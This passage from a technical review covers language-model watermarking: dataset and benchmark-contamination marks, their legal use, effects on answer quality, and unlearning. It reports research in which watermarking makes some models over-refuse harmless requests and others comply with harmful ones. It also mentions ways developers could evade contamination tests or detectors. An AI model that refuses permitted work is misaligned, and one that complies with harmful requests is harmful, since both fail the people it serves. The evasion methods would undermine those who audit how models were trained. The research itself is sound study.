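Here $m$ is the number of private versions, $n$ is the number of documents, and $\bar d$ and $s_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences. If 600 documents have an average difference of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.4, then $t$ is −3.06 and the p-value is about 0.001. Each document serves as its own control, so it doesn't matter that some documents are harder to predict than others.

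The researchers trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, on another 6.7 billion tokens. These included rephrased questions from four benchmarks, each of which appeared only once and made up less than 0.001 percent of the text.

| Benchmark | STAMP | Rephrasing without a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.00012 | 0.02 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.00028 | 0.005 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.0007 | 0.02 |
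| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0000066 | 0.0014 |

The watermark made the p-values 18 to 212 times smaller, although the test doesn't check for green tokens. The different keys only make the versions differ more from one another and contain more surprising words, which a model remembers better. In other experiments, STAMP detected a set of paper abstracts with a p-value of about 3 in a trillion and 44 blog posts with a p-value of 0.0024.

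STAMP's p-values are less reliable than those from a test based on a random draw of whole keys. Huang and colleagues tested STAMP on models that had not seen the marked data and found that it can raise more false alarms than its threshold allows. A likely reason is that all the published documents share a key. If a model by chance assigns high probability to the words this key favors, that bias affects every document, but the $t$-test treats the documents as independent. Drawing a separate key for each document, which STAMP allows, should reduce the problem.

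*Perturb Your Data* (2025) also tests whether a model was trained on rephrased text, and it chooses the rephrasings using scores from a separate model. Choosing them at random made the test wrongly flag a model that had not been trained on the rephrased Wikipedia text. With scored rephrasings, the p-values for trained and untrained models differed by a factor of more than a billion.

### Detecting leaked benchmark questions

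In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) looked for the watermark itself. They rephrased three benchmarks with a green-list watermark, using γ = 0.5, δ = 4 and a window of two tokens. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens, including the benchmark questions and answers 0, 4, 8 or 16 times. To detect the watermark, they used the radioactivity test for open models, which feeds the marked text to the model and counts how many of its predicted tokens are on the green list.

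The table gives the p-value and, in brackets, how many percentage points the model gained on the benchmark by having seen it.

| Times in training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 (0) | 0.5 (0) | 0.13 (0) |
| 4 | $10^{-3}$ (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | $2\times10^{-6}$ (+5.1) |
| 8 | $3\times10^{-6}$ (+9.5) | $3\times10^{-5}$ (+9.9) | below $10^{-12}$ (+10.2) |
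| 16 | below $10^{-12}$ (+18.2) | below $10^{-12}$ (+24.9) | below $10^{-12}$ (+23.5) |

The test finds stronger evidence of a leak when the leak raises the model's score more, so it is least reliable when the leak has little effect. Smaller models needed more repetitions of the leaked data to gain as much, but their p-values were similar for the same gain. When the gain on MMLU was about 6 points, the p-value was about $10^{-5}$ in models with 135 million, 360 million and 1 billion parameters.

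A longer window made the test stronger here, although it had weakened the trace in earlier experiments on fine-tuned models. On ARC-Easy with 16 repetitions, the p-value was $10^{-6}$ with a fixed green list, $10^{-26}$ with a window of one and $10^{-39}$ with a window of two. The benchmark is so small that the number of usable tokens matters most. Excluding repeats left 5,000 tokens to test with the fixed list and 47,000 with a window of two.

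The test is meant to detect accidental leaks. A developer who wants to cheat can evade it by rephrasing the questions again, or by training the model to predict only the answers and not the questions. Sander and colleagues suggest marking the answers too, but many are too short to carry a mark.

### What rephrasing costs

Marking a text by rephrasing it changes wording that the writer chose with care. Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to judge marked versions of their own abstracts. Of 40 abstracts, the researchers preferred the marked version of 4, accepted 24, and wanted small changes to 11 and large changes to 1. A model's ratings are a poor substitute for the writer's, since GPT-4 rated 99 percent of a larger set as acceptable or better, compared with the researchers' 70 percent.

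Rephrasing does more damage to literature. Fernandez and colleagues had a small Llama model rephrase part of *A Christmas Carol* with Aaronson's watermark. The model turned Scrooge's pun that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about the ghost into a remark about gristle and flesh, and dropped a crumb of cheese from his list of things that might have upset his stomach. The passage still scored 0.90 for similarity to the original on the automatic measure, and the watermark had a p-value of 0.000017.

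Larger models preserved the meaning better but left weaker marks. Beam search can improve this trade-off, but it is slower. When the model rephrased texts of 4,000 tokens in one go, it shortened them to 70 percent of their length. Rephrasing them 500 tokens at a time kept 86 percent of the length and made the watermark far stronger. A strong mark reduced similarity to the original more in Russian than in English, although the similarity measure may be less accurate for Russian.

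Rephrased code also has to keep working. At a high temperature of 1.4, Llama-3.1-8B kept 71 percent of the programs working, and the detector found 29 percent of those at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The 70-billion-parameter version kept 90 percent working, and the detector found none of them.

Rephrasing usually does little harm to a benchmark. In both studies, most models scored about the same on the rephrased questions as on the originals, though one small model rose from 38 to 42 percent on MMLU. It did so even when the rephrased questions had no watermark, so the rephrasing caused the rise. Some science questions also stopped making logical sense when rephrased, but using a larger model to rewrite them fixed this.

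### Invented facts

Cui, Wei and colleagues leave the original sentences alone and add a fact that exists nowhere else. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, they make the mark as follows:

1. They pick a type of thing, such as a food, and have a language model invent a name for it. One result is "Heritage Pie".
2. For each of several attributes, a model lists about 50 plausible values. The program draws one at random, which makes the pie Argentinian, with pheasant, okra and papaya.
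3. Another model writes many different documents about the pie, and the owner publishes them alongside the real ones or inside them.

The test compares the model's loss on the true combination with its loss on 1,000 others, such as a French pie with turkey. Four attributes with 50 values each give 6.25 million possible combinations.

In models with 160 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, the mark became significant once there were 256 marked documents, which made up less than 0.1 percent of the text. More attributes made the mark stronger, and a larger training set made it weaker. When there were few marked documents, exact copies of one document worked better than varied ones, but the difference shrank as the number grew.

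Marks are harder to filter out when their wording varies. Cui and colleagues tested three kinds of mark against a filter that deletes long passages occurring more than once. It removed about half of the copies of an identical 100-token text, but missed random 10-character strings, which were too short, and invented facts, which were worded differently in each document. A second filter, which removes nearly identical documents, caught none of the three. They then built a filter to detect marks by looking for short phrases that are unusually frequent or surprising. The random strings and identical texts stood out, but the invented facts looked like ordinary text. The experiment didn't test whether a more determined developer could find marks by searching for names that occur on only one publisher's site.

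The mark also survived further training. The team gave OLMo-7B, which had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, another 100 million tokens with 1,000 documents about the pie. The true combination scored 5.4 standard deviations below the alternatives, and 4.6 below after the model had learned to answer trivia questions. When the researchers then asked the model about the pie, it named the right attributes 76.5 percent of the time, so this test works on a chatbot that reveals only its answers.

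The invented passages add false information to the training data. Cui and colleagues propose hiding them from human visitors and argue that only unauthorized crawlers would then collect them. But search engines and developers with a license may collect the hidden text too.

### New designs for closed models

Most commercial chatbots don't provide the probabilities that perplexity tests require. In 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed a mark that a dataset's owner can detect in generated text and that doesn't require invented facts. The owner secretly draws 250 pairs of words that are common in the dataset, such as "primarily" and "occurs". A language model then makes only the edits needed for the two words of each pair to appear together more often. Any chatbot that follows instructions can do this.

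To test a model, the owner has it write thousands of texts and checks which word pairs appear together more often than in the original data. If 2 percent of all possible pairs do, about 5 of the 250 secret pairs should be among them by chance. If 14 are, the p-value is about 0.0006. The p-value is again valid because the owner drew the secret pairs at random, so the output of a model that wasn't trained on the marked data can't depend on which pairs were drawn.

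In tests on four models and three benchmarks, the owner detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at a false positive rate of 5 percent. TRACE, an earlier method that also needs only the model's answers, succeeded in 36 runs, and the radioactivity test on generated text succeeded in 10. Each test used 20,000 answers, and each model was trained on the marked questions three times during fine-tuning. The experiments don't show whether the mark would still be detectable in a model trained on it only once, among trillions of tokens.

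*SLIM* (2026) marks a dataset by giving similar openings very different continuations, so that a model trained on it becomes uncertain how to continue such openings. Huang and colleagues object that this distorts the text's meaning, which rules the method out for benchmarks.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) compares a model's log-probabilities on questions about planted text with those on matched control questions. Its test converts the p-value into a score that should follow a standard normal curve for a model that wasn't trained on the planted text, so a cutoff of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 5 percent. This rate holds only for large samples, and only if such a model would assign equal probability to both sets of questions. Random selection can guarantee that match, which choosing controls by hand can't.

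### How the designs compare

The numbers in the table come from different models and training sets, so they give only a rough idea of how much text an owner needs.

| Mark | Amount that worked | Deduplication and filtering | Access needed | Damage to the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | About 90 occurrences in BLOOM-176B | Survives ordinary filters if short, but easy to find | Probabilities | Little if hidden |
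| Trap sentence | 1,000 copies of 100 tokens, with weak results | Removing repeated passages deletes exact copies | Probabilities | Severe unless hidden |
| Rephrasing, STAMP | Several hundred documents, once each | No repeated text to remove | Probabilities | Changes in style and sometimes meaning |
| Rephrasing, green-list test | 4 to 16 repetitions of a benchmark | Removing repeated copies weakens it | Predicted tokens | Changes in style and sometimes meaning |
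| Invented fact | 256 documents in a small model | Survived all three filters | Answers are enough | False statements |
| Word pairs | 1,000 questions, three times in fine-tuning | Survived light editing | Answers are enough | Small local changes |

Marks aren't always more sensitive than membership inference. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 1,500 documents about invented events. They divided the documents into groups, rephrased each group with its own green-list key, and trained Qwen3-1.7B models on the rephrased documents and web text. For each model, they trained a matching one on the unmarked versions.

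With 16 groups and a single pass, the watermark test had an AUC of 0.57. The AUC rose to 0.84 after four passes and to almost 1 after eight. The main membership tests scored at least 0.97 after one pass. In longer runs of 10 billion tokens, the watermark test clearly separated marked from unmarked models only when training started from scratch and the documents appeared eight or sixteen times. Membership inference was nearly perfect throughout.

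These results are much better than the near-chance ones on CroissantLLM, but the conditions were much easier. The tests pooled whole groups of documents instead of judging one book, the training sets were far smaller, and the invented events appeared nowhere else. The membership tests also used either comparable documents known not to be in the training set or a collection of models trained with and without each group. A publisher suing an AI company usually has neither, so it can't set a threshold with a known false positive rate. STAMP, which wasn't part of this comparison, avoids this problem by using its private versions as the comparable documents.

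Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that the watermark test depends on how the owner feeds in the text. The training program packs several documents into chunks of 4,096 tokens. Testing with the same chunks raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.88 in one case, but an owner cannot know how a developer packed the data.

Ranking the owner's key among a million random ones gives an exact p-value. Even so, one of the two keys in the longer runs scored higher than the other on models that were not trained on the marked text. This happened when training started from an existing model, but hardly at all when it started from scratch. An owner with such a key may therefore wrongly accuse every developer who builds on the same base model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend screening keys before using them. The random keys used for comparison should then pass the same check, or the ranking is no longer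 fair.

### What a positive test proves to a court

A low p-value is evidence that text with the owner's mark influenced the model. To persuade a court, the owner must also show that they drew the key at random before publishing the text. They could prove this by depositing the key and the rules of the test with a notary before publication. Otherwise, they could look at the scores first and choose a key that ranks first. The court should also ask how many models the owner tested. If the owner runs independent tests on 200 innocent models with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18 percent.

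The test doesn't show how the text reached the developer. A crawler may have collected it against the publisher's wishes, someone may have reposted the articles on a forum, or a data broker may have sold a collection that contained them. An invented fact can even reach the training data through another chatbot's answers. An owner can narrow down the possible routes by giving each licensee or website a version with its own key. Each key then marks less text, and the experiment with 16 groups shows how quickly that weakens the trace. Separate keys could later help check whether a developer has deleted one owner's text.

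A positive test also doesn't show how many of the documents the developer used, or whether using them was illegal. Wei and colleagues note that training on protected works isn't automatically copyright infringement. In the United States, that can depend on fair use. In the EU, commercial developers have to respect an owner's decision to opt out of text and data mining, so proof of training matters more directly there. The *New York Times* could support its 2023 lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI by showing that ChatGPT reproduced long passages from its articles. Models rarely memorize a text that appears only a few times, so most owners can't do that, and a mark may be the best evidence available to them.

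The other obstacle is access to the model's probabilities, which most tests need. A court could order a company to provide them. Sander and colleagues point out that a company could also run the benchmark test itself without releasing its model, but outsiders would then have to trust the result.

A negative test does not prove that a developer left the marked dataset out of training. The developer may have filtered out the mark or rephrased the documents, or the training set may have been so large that the mark's effect on the model is too weak to detect. Owners also cannot add marks to copies that crawlers have already collected.

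## Effects on the quality, safety and accuracy of model answers

A watermark can harm answers in two ways. While a chatbot writes, the watermark's key may cause it to choose a wrong word instead of a right one. A model that later trains on the marked text may also learn the mistakes it contains.

### Early tests on labels, questions and translations

Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023), in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, tested the green list watermark and two related watermarks on LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B and OPT 6.8B. These models are old, but the results show which tasks watermarking can easily degrade. The watermarks were strong enough for the detector to catch 75 percent of watermarked texts 50 tokens long, at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

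Ajith and colleagues measured how much watermarks reduced a model's advantage over guessing. For example, if guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on yes-or-no questions and a model's accuracy falls from 80 to 76 percent, the model has lost 4 points of its 30-point advantage, or 13 percent. The average loss was 10 to 20 percent in classification, about 7 percent in multiple choice, 10 to 15 percent in short answers and 5 to 15 percent in translation.

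Ajith and colleagues attribute the gap between classification and multiple choice to the length of the options. A label such as "yes" can be a single token, so whether that token is green can decide the answer. In the multiple-choice tests, the options averaged 17 or 34 words, long enough for each to have a similar share of green tokens.

Classification results also depended heavily on the key. The prompt always ended with the same words, such as "Answer:", so the green list for the label was the same for every question. If "yes" is green and "no" is red, the watermark biases the model towards "yes" on every question. Other keys have the opposite effect or none, so averaging over keys reduces the bias, but an operator who uses a single key gets that key's full bias. For OPT, about 19 percent of keys reduced accuracy on yes-or-no questions to the level of guessing.

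Code and mathematics are fragile for another reason: one wrong token can ruin the result. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, and at each position the model gives the correct token a probability of 99.9 percent and a single wrong token the remaining 0.1 percent. Without a watermark, the whole program is correct 90 percent of the time. With a green list (γ at 0.5, δ at 2), this falls to about 79 percent, because the correct token is red and the wrong one is green at a quarter of the positions.

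### Truthfulness, refusals and unsafe answers

Developers train chatbots to be truthful and to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested whether this training still works when a model's output is watermarked. The tests used a green list and Aaronson's scheme at a temperature of 1, mostly on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-8B.

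Truthfulness fell in all four models, as graded by GPT-4o-mini on questions that invite common misconceptions. The green list reduced it more than Aaronson's scheme did. Verma and colleagues tested safety with 3,819 harmful prompts and excessive caution with 680 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program).

Watermarking made some models more cautious and others more compliant. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but only because it refused more requests of every kind. Its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2 percent with the green list and 43.5 percent with Aaronson's scheme. With the same two schemes, Qwen2-7B's refusals of harmless requests fell by 7.0 and 9.1 percent respectively, while its unsafe answers rose by 1.2 and 3.9 percent. LLaMA-8B and Mistral-7B also gave more unsafe answers, but their refusals of harmless requests barely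 changed. Verma and colleagues call the shift towards caution guard amplification and the shift towards compliance guard attenuation.

The effects also appeared in larger models. Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers under both schemes, and Qwen2.5-14B became more cautious with the green list. Truthfulness fell substantially in Mistral-Small-24B but hardly at all in the other two.

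### How one word can turn a refusal into compliance

In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to get a credit card in their dog's name. Without a watermark, LLaMA-8B replied that this was highly unlikely to work. With a green-list watermark, it began "To obtain a credit card in your dog's name" and, as models usually do after such an opening, went on to answer, listing steps that started with a valid identification number for the dog.

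A watermark changes the odds of a refusal in the same way as the odds of any other word. Suppose the model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 90 percent of the time and with compliance 10 percent, each starting with its own token. With the values from Verma and colleagues' example, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the chance of a refusal drops to 55 percent if the refusing token is red and the complying one green. Averaged over all keys, it drops to 85 percent, so compliance rises from 10 to 15 percent. Likewise, if the model refuses a harmless request 10 percent of the time, the watermark raises that to 15 percent. On average, the boost favours whichever reaction was less likely, so it can make a model comply with more harmful requests and also refuse more harmless ones.

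A single key can have a much larger effect than the average across keys. Chat programs put the same marker before every answer, so if the context window reaches back into the prompt, the first word of every answer gets the same green list. That list can favor words that begin a refusal or words that begin a compliant answer, just as it can favor one label over another after "Answer:".

Verma and colleagues explain the contrast between models differently, suggesting that words that matter for safety may fall on the red list more often in some models and on the green list more often in others. But the lists are random, so any such effect should average out over many keys. I think the contrast is more likely to come from differences in the models' original probabilities, together with the chance effects of a particular key, than from any lasting link between a word's colour and its meaning.

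Chance and repetition probably also explain why Aaronson's scheme changed the models' behaviour. If a scheme leaves the probability of every whole answer unchanged when averaged over keys, it cannot change the average rate of refusals. Any real change must come from something this guarantee doesn't cover, such as repeated context windows or the use of one particular key.

### Choosing the best of several answers

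Verma and colleagues' remedy is to generate two to four marked answers and keep the one that a reward model, trained on human preferences, scores highest. If the scores follow a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the watermark lowers the average by $\varepsilon$, the best of $n$ answers differs from a single unmarked answer by at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi\ln 2}}\sqrt{\ln n}-\varepsilon.$$

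With two answers the gain is $0.56\,\sigma$, so they make up for any loss smaller than that. Further answers add less and less.

Using a reward model to choose the best of four answers restored truthfulness to at least the unwatermarked level in all four of the smaller models, and it also reduced unsafe answers. A second reward model gave similar results. The method hardly weakened detection. For LLaMA-8B with a green list, the detector missed 6.4 percent of the texts instead of 6.5 percent. Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity did not work, because a fluent answer can still be false or dangerous.

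The comparison favors the watermarked model, since an unmarked model would also improve if it could choose among four answers. The remedy also requires the answers to differ, and Aaronson's scheme does not produce different answers. Verma and colleagues therefore add a second random draw, but the scheme is then no longer distortion-free. For example, a word with a probability of 90 percent drops to about 82 percent on average.

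### Facts copied from a source

Chatbots often answer from a document supplied by a user or search engine. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models Wikipedia passages and asked 1,000 questions about numbers, dates, identifiers and other facts in them. They adjusted each watermarking scheme to reach the same detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The table shows the net loss of accuracy for LLaMA 3.1 8B in percentage points.

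| Scheme | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET (green list only where entropy is high) | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| GumbelSoft (a more varied form of Aaronson's scheme) | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark (an unbiased reweighting scheme) | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style tournament | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

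Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar figures. With the green list, numbers and dates suffered most.

Watermarking is difficult here because copying facts leaves little choice of words. The unmarked answers had a perplexity of only 1.45. Detecting 90 percent of such answers required a bias toward the green list so strong that perplexity rose to 12.98. In the earlier tests on web text, a δ of 2 raised perplexity by only about a fifth.

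A watermark can cause an error directly, for example when its key favours "May 21" over the correct "May 12", but other errors build up over the answer. Ye and colleagues switched the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact and measured the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the text it is processing. The model still gave less attention to the relevant facts when the preceding words carried a stronger watermark. The drop was larger when the question came later in the answer, and after about 70 tokens this gradual effect caused more errors than the direct one.

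Their remedy addresses each cause separately. The program does not mark tokens that express facts from the source, and it raises the model's attention to those facts. At 90 percent detection, the first step cut the green list's loss from 12.9 points to 2.4, and both steps together cut it to 0.9. The remedy works only if the program can find the relevant facts in the supplied text, so it would not help a model that answers from memory.

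Dang and colleagues also argue that "distortion-free" watermarks can lead a model to alter names and invent details. In their example, a watermarked news text mentions a 28-hour sale that the unwatermarked version does not. But two unwatermarked answers to the same prompt can differ just as much, so a single pair of texts is weak evidence that the watermark caused the difference. Ye and colleagues' comparison is stronger because it checks each answer against a source.

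### Right answers with wrong reasons

Multiple-choice scores can miss damage from watermarking to a model's explanations. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested five schemes on medical questions, including 2,000 from US licensing exams. The table gives accuracy on those exams with SynthID-Text and, in brackets, the share of answers detected as watermarked at a 1 percent false positive rate. The standard setting has two candidates per match, and the strongest has four to six.

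| Model | No watermark | Two candidates | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.2% | 69.5% (91%) | 68.8% (100%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.5% | 81.2% (48%) | 79.3% (99%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.0% | 89.8% (38%) | 90.3% (93%) |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 73.8% | 75.9% (23%) | 59.2% (93%) |
| UltraMedical-70B | 86.6% | 87.0% (67%) | 63.1% (99%) |

The standard setting did little harm. The strongest setting badly damaged two medical models, but a general model of the same size still performed well.

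Rieff and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash check the reasoning. At the strongest setting, the share of Phi-4's answers that were correct but contained a flaw rose from 11.4 to 26.3 percent, while accuracy fell by only about 3 points. Errors across the schemes and models included "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels and a nonexistent antibiotic called naftifloxacin. A physician checked 650 of the items Gemini had judged. Their agreement was 0.75 on invented terms but only 0.42 on misused ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the counts of misused terms are less certain.

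A simple precaution for models that reason at length before answering is to mark only the final answer. Rieff and colleagues used a green list to compare this with marking the reasoning as well. At a δ of 5, Qwen-3.5-27B scored 94.1 percent with only the answer marked and 77.1 percent with everything marked, against 94.6 percent unmarked. The detector found nearly 99 percent of the final answers even when the reasoning was unmarked. Marking the reasoning also made the output of the four models tested 36 to 69 percent longer, because they kept rechecking points they had already settled.

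*Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) applies the same principle and adjusts the strength of the mark according to how well each candidate word fits the preceding reasoning. The drawback is that the unmarked reasoning, which a competitor would most like to copy, leaves no trace in a student model that trains on it.

### Why providers find no noticeable loss

Google found no significant difference in user ratings in a live test of Gemini, and OpenAI found no practically meaningful loss on benchmarks. These findings are consistent with the experiments above, which mostly used stronger marks. Google tested a non-distorting version of the tournament, and models with that setting also scored close to the unmarked models in Rieff and colleagues' exams.

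The researchers also required a higher detection rate than providers do. Rieff and colleagues checked the reasoning at settings that caught at least 99 percent of answers, whereas OpenAI's detector finds about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology at the same false positive rate. Phi-4's rate of confident errors was about 12 percent without a watermark. With SynthID-Text, it stayed near 14 percent while detection was between 48 and 84 percent, then rose to 25 percent at 99 percent detection. A provider that accepts missing some texts can avoid most of this damage.

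Model size explains less. Llama-3.1-70B was stable, but the two medical models of the same size were not. In Verma and colleagues' tests on the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were less sensitive to the green list on safety but more sensitive to Aaronson's scheme.

The measured effect of a watermark also depends on the measure used, since user ratings can miss a wrong date and exam scores can miss a bad explanation. *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation Due to LLM Watermarking* warns that simple measures of perplexity and diversity can hide a watermark's flaws. For example, Ye and colleagues found that a general method for reducing false statements cut the perplexity of green-list answers from 12.98 to 2.84, but the loss of accuracy only fell from 12.9 points to 9.6.

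None of these researchers tested Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT with the watermark on and off. Outsiders usually can't switch it off, so the providers would have to run that comparison or allow someone else to. The comparison should cover factual accuracy, refusals and reasoning as well as user ratings.

### What a student learns besides the mark

A student model imitates its training text, including any errors that the watermark caused. Sander and colleagues compared versions of Llama-1-7B fine-tuned on answers from Llama 2, with a different share of watermarked answers for each version. The same procedure produced the watermarked and unwatermarked answers, but they were not rewordings of each other.

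| Share marked | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | MMLU (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 33.6 |
| 5% | 35.7 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 35.0 |
| 100% | 36.4 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 31.0 |

The scores do not decline steadily as the share of marked data rises. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop from 12.8 to 9.8 percent is a difference of five programs. The lower MMLU score with fully marked data is harder to attribute to chance in the questions, but only one student was trained on each mixture, and the one trained on half-marked data did better than the one trained on unmarked data. The students were also weak at mathematics and code to begin with, which makes small losses hard to detect.

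The evidence on style is more limited. When asked for three ways to protect the environment, the student trained on unmarked text gave a numbered list, while the students trained on 10 and 100 percent marked text each gave one short sentence. All three answers were sensible, and one question isn't enough to tell whether the mark caused the difference. A stronger mark can affect style. In the French experiment described earlier, a student that imitated a green list with a δ of 4 kept most of its test accuracy but wrote much worse prose.

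The trace seems largely separate from the student's abilities, as the *Watermark Basins* experiments suggested. But the student could still learn errors from the teacher's text. Developers often keep only solutions with the correct final answer, and that filter would not catch the flawed explanations that Rieff and colleagues found.

The benchmarks in the table don't measure refusals or truthfulness, so they can't show whether a student model inherits the changes that Verma and colleagues saw in watermarked models. To test this directly, researchers would need to generate answers to the same prompts with and without a watermark, train several students on each set, and compare the students' safety and accuracy. They would also need to use several keys to separate the effect of watermarking itself from the effect of a particular key.

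### Side effects of marks in datasets

Marks that owners place in documents can teach a model useless or false information. The clearest case is "Heritage Pie", a dish invented as a mark. The owner's test succeeds when the trained model names the pie's attributes, but a user who asks about the pie then gets a confident description of it as if it were real.

The harm is small if nobody asks the chatbot about the invented pie. It grows if the invented name resembles a real one, or if people publish the chatbot's answers and other developers train on them. An owner can reduce the risk by choosing a distinctive name and a harmless subject. An invented drug or court ruling would be much riskier than a pie. The owner's test doesn't show whether the false documents also affect the model's answers about real food. The owner would need to ask separate questions to find out.

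A random string contains no false claims, and a model with a lower loss on it may still never write it in an answer. Repeated trap sentences mainly waste training, since over half of the training on a book can go to one passage if the developer doesn't remove them. Rephrased documents add no extra text of this kind, but a model trained on them can learn any mistakes the rephrasing introduced.

### Filtering machine-written text out of training data

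A watermark could also improve future models by helping developers avoid training on machine-written text. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* lists this as one use, and the 2011 scheme for machine translation presumably had the same purpose.

Models trained on the output of earlier models can become repetitive or incoherent, a problem called model collapse. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) reports experiments with two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. A detector estimated which training texts were machine-written, and the training program sampled texts according to those estimates. This prevented collapse in every case tested. When the pool of texts was half human-written and half machine-written, the resulting models did better than models trained on the human text alone, so removing all machine-written text may not be best.

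That detector did not look for a watermark, so the experiment doesn't show how well a watermark filter would work. A watermark filter has the advantage of a known false positive rate, but it finds only text marked with a key that the developer can test for. Suppose 300 of 1,000 documents are machine-written, half of these carry such a mark, and the filter finds 80 percent of the marked ones. It removes 120 machine-written documents and, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, about 7 human-written ones, which lowers the machine-written share from 30 percent to about 21 percent.

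A watermark filter catches long, unedited prose most easily and tends to miss code, short answers and paraphrases, so the machine-written text that remains over-represents those kinds. The filter may also discard a person's own essay because a chatbot polished it. A developer could combine the filter with an ordinary detector and judge doubtful documents by their quality instead of their origin.

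Companies can filter out their own chatbots' text most easily, because they hold the watermark keys. If they shared detectors, other developers could filter out that text too, and so avoid accidentally training on a competitor's answers. But a developer who wanted to copy a chatbot could use the same detector to pick out answers with little or no watermark, which would leave less evidence in the model trained on them. Filtering has to happen before training, because once a model has learned from watermarked text, its developer has to retrain it or try unlearning.

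## Unlearning from watermarked text

To make a model forget a text, a developer usually trains it further on that text with the training objective reversed. The text, called the forget set, may carry a watermark because it came from a watermarked chatbot or because its owner published a watermarked rewording. Developers also sometimes have a language model write or rephrase text for the forget set, because they have only a rough description of the subject or because the original documents are too sensitive to share. Claude now watermarks its text everywhere and ChatGPT does so in the EU, so this substitute text will often carry a watermark.

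Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, tested whether marks of this kind interfere with unlearning. Their models had learned the material from unmarked text, and only the forget set carried a mark. The experiments therefore show how a mark affects unlearning, but not whether unlearning can remove a mark a model has already learned.

### Two ways to make a model forget

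Wang and colleagues used two methods, NPO and RMU. Both adjust the model's weights to minimize a sum of two losses,

$$\ell_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}},$$

where the first is small when the model has forgotten the forget set, the second is small when it still handles the retain set well, and λ sets the balance.

The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards and makes the forget text less and less probable. This loss has no lower limit, so the program keeps pushing long after the text is gone, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, add a brake. Their loss, NPO, is

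$$\ell_{\text{forget}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln(1+r^{\beta})\bigr],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the forget text $y$ after the prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the same probability under the original model, and β controls how soon the brake takes hold. Each text pushes on the weights as it would in gradient ascent, but multiplied by

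$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, $r$ is 1, so $W$ is also 1. With β at 0.1, $W$ falls to 0.1 once the text's probability has fallen by a factor of about six trillion. A 100-token passage reaches that point when the probability of a typical token drops by a quarter. The retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

RMU, short for representation misdirection unlearning, works inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to produce meaningless numbers there whenever it reads the forget text:

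$$\ell_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_\theta(x)-M_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the layer's output for text $x$, $M_0(x)$ is the original model's output, $u$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its length. On the retain set, the layer's output should match $M_0(x)$.

The later layers then receive only noise. When Wang and colleagues asked their unlearned models to continue a passage about viruses that carry genes into cells, the models printed line breaks, number signs and quotation marks. A model that had never read about the subject would more likely write fluent sentences with mistakes, so the symbols fail the strict definition of unlearning, even though they reveal nothing dangerous.

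A watermark probably matters more for NPO than for RMU, because NPO lowers the probability of the exact words in the forget set. The RMU loss contains no word probabilities, so the wording matters only insofar as it changes how the model represents the passage.

### Results on hazardous biology

The main test uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to measure knowledge that could help someone build a weapon (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. The forget set for biology consists of research papers that experts used to write the questions.

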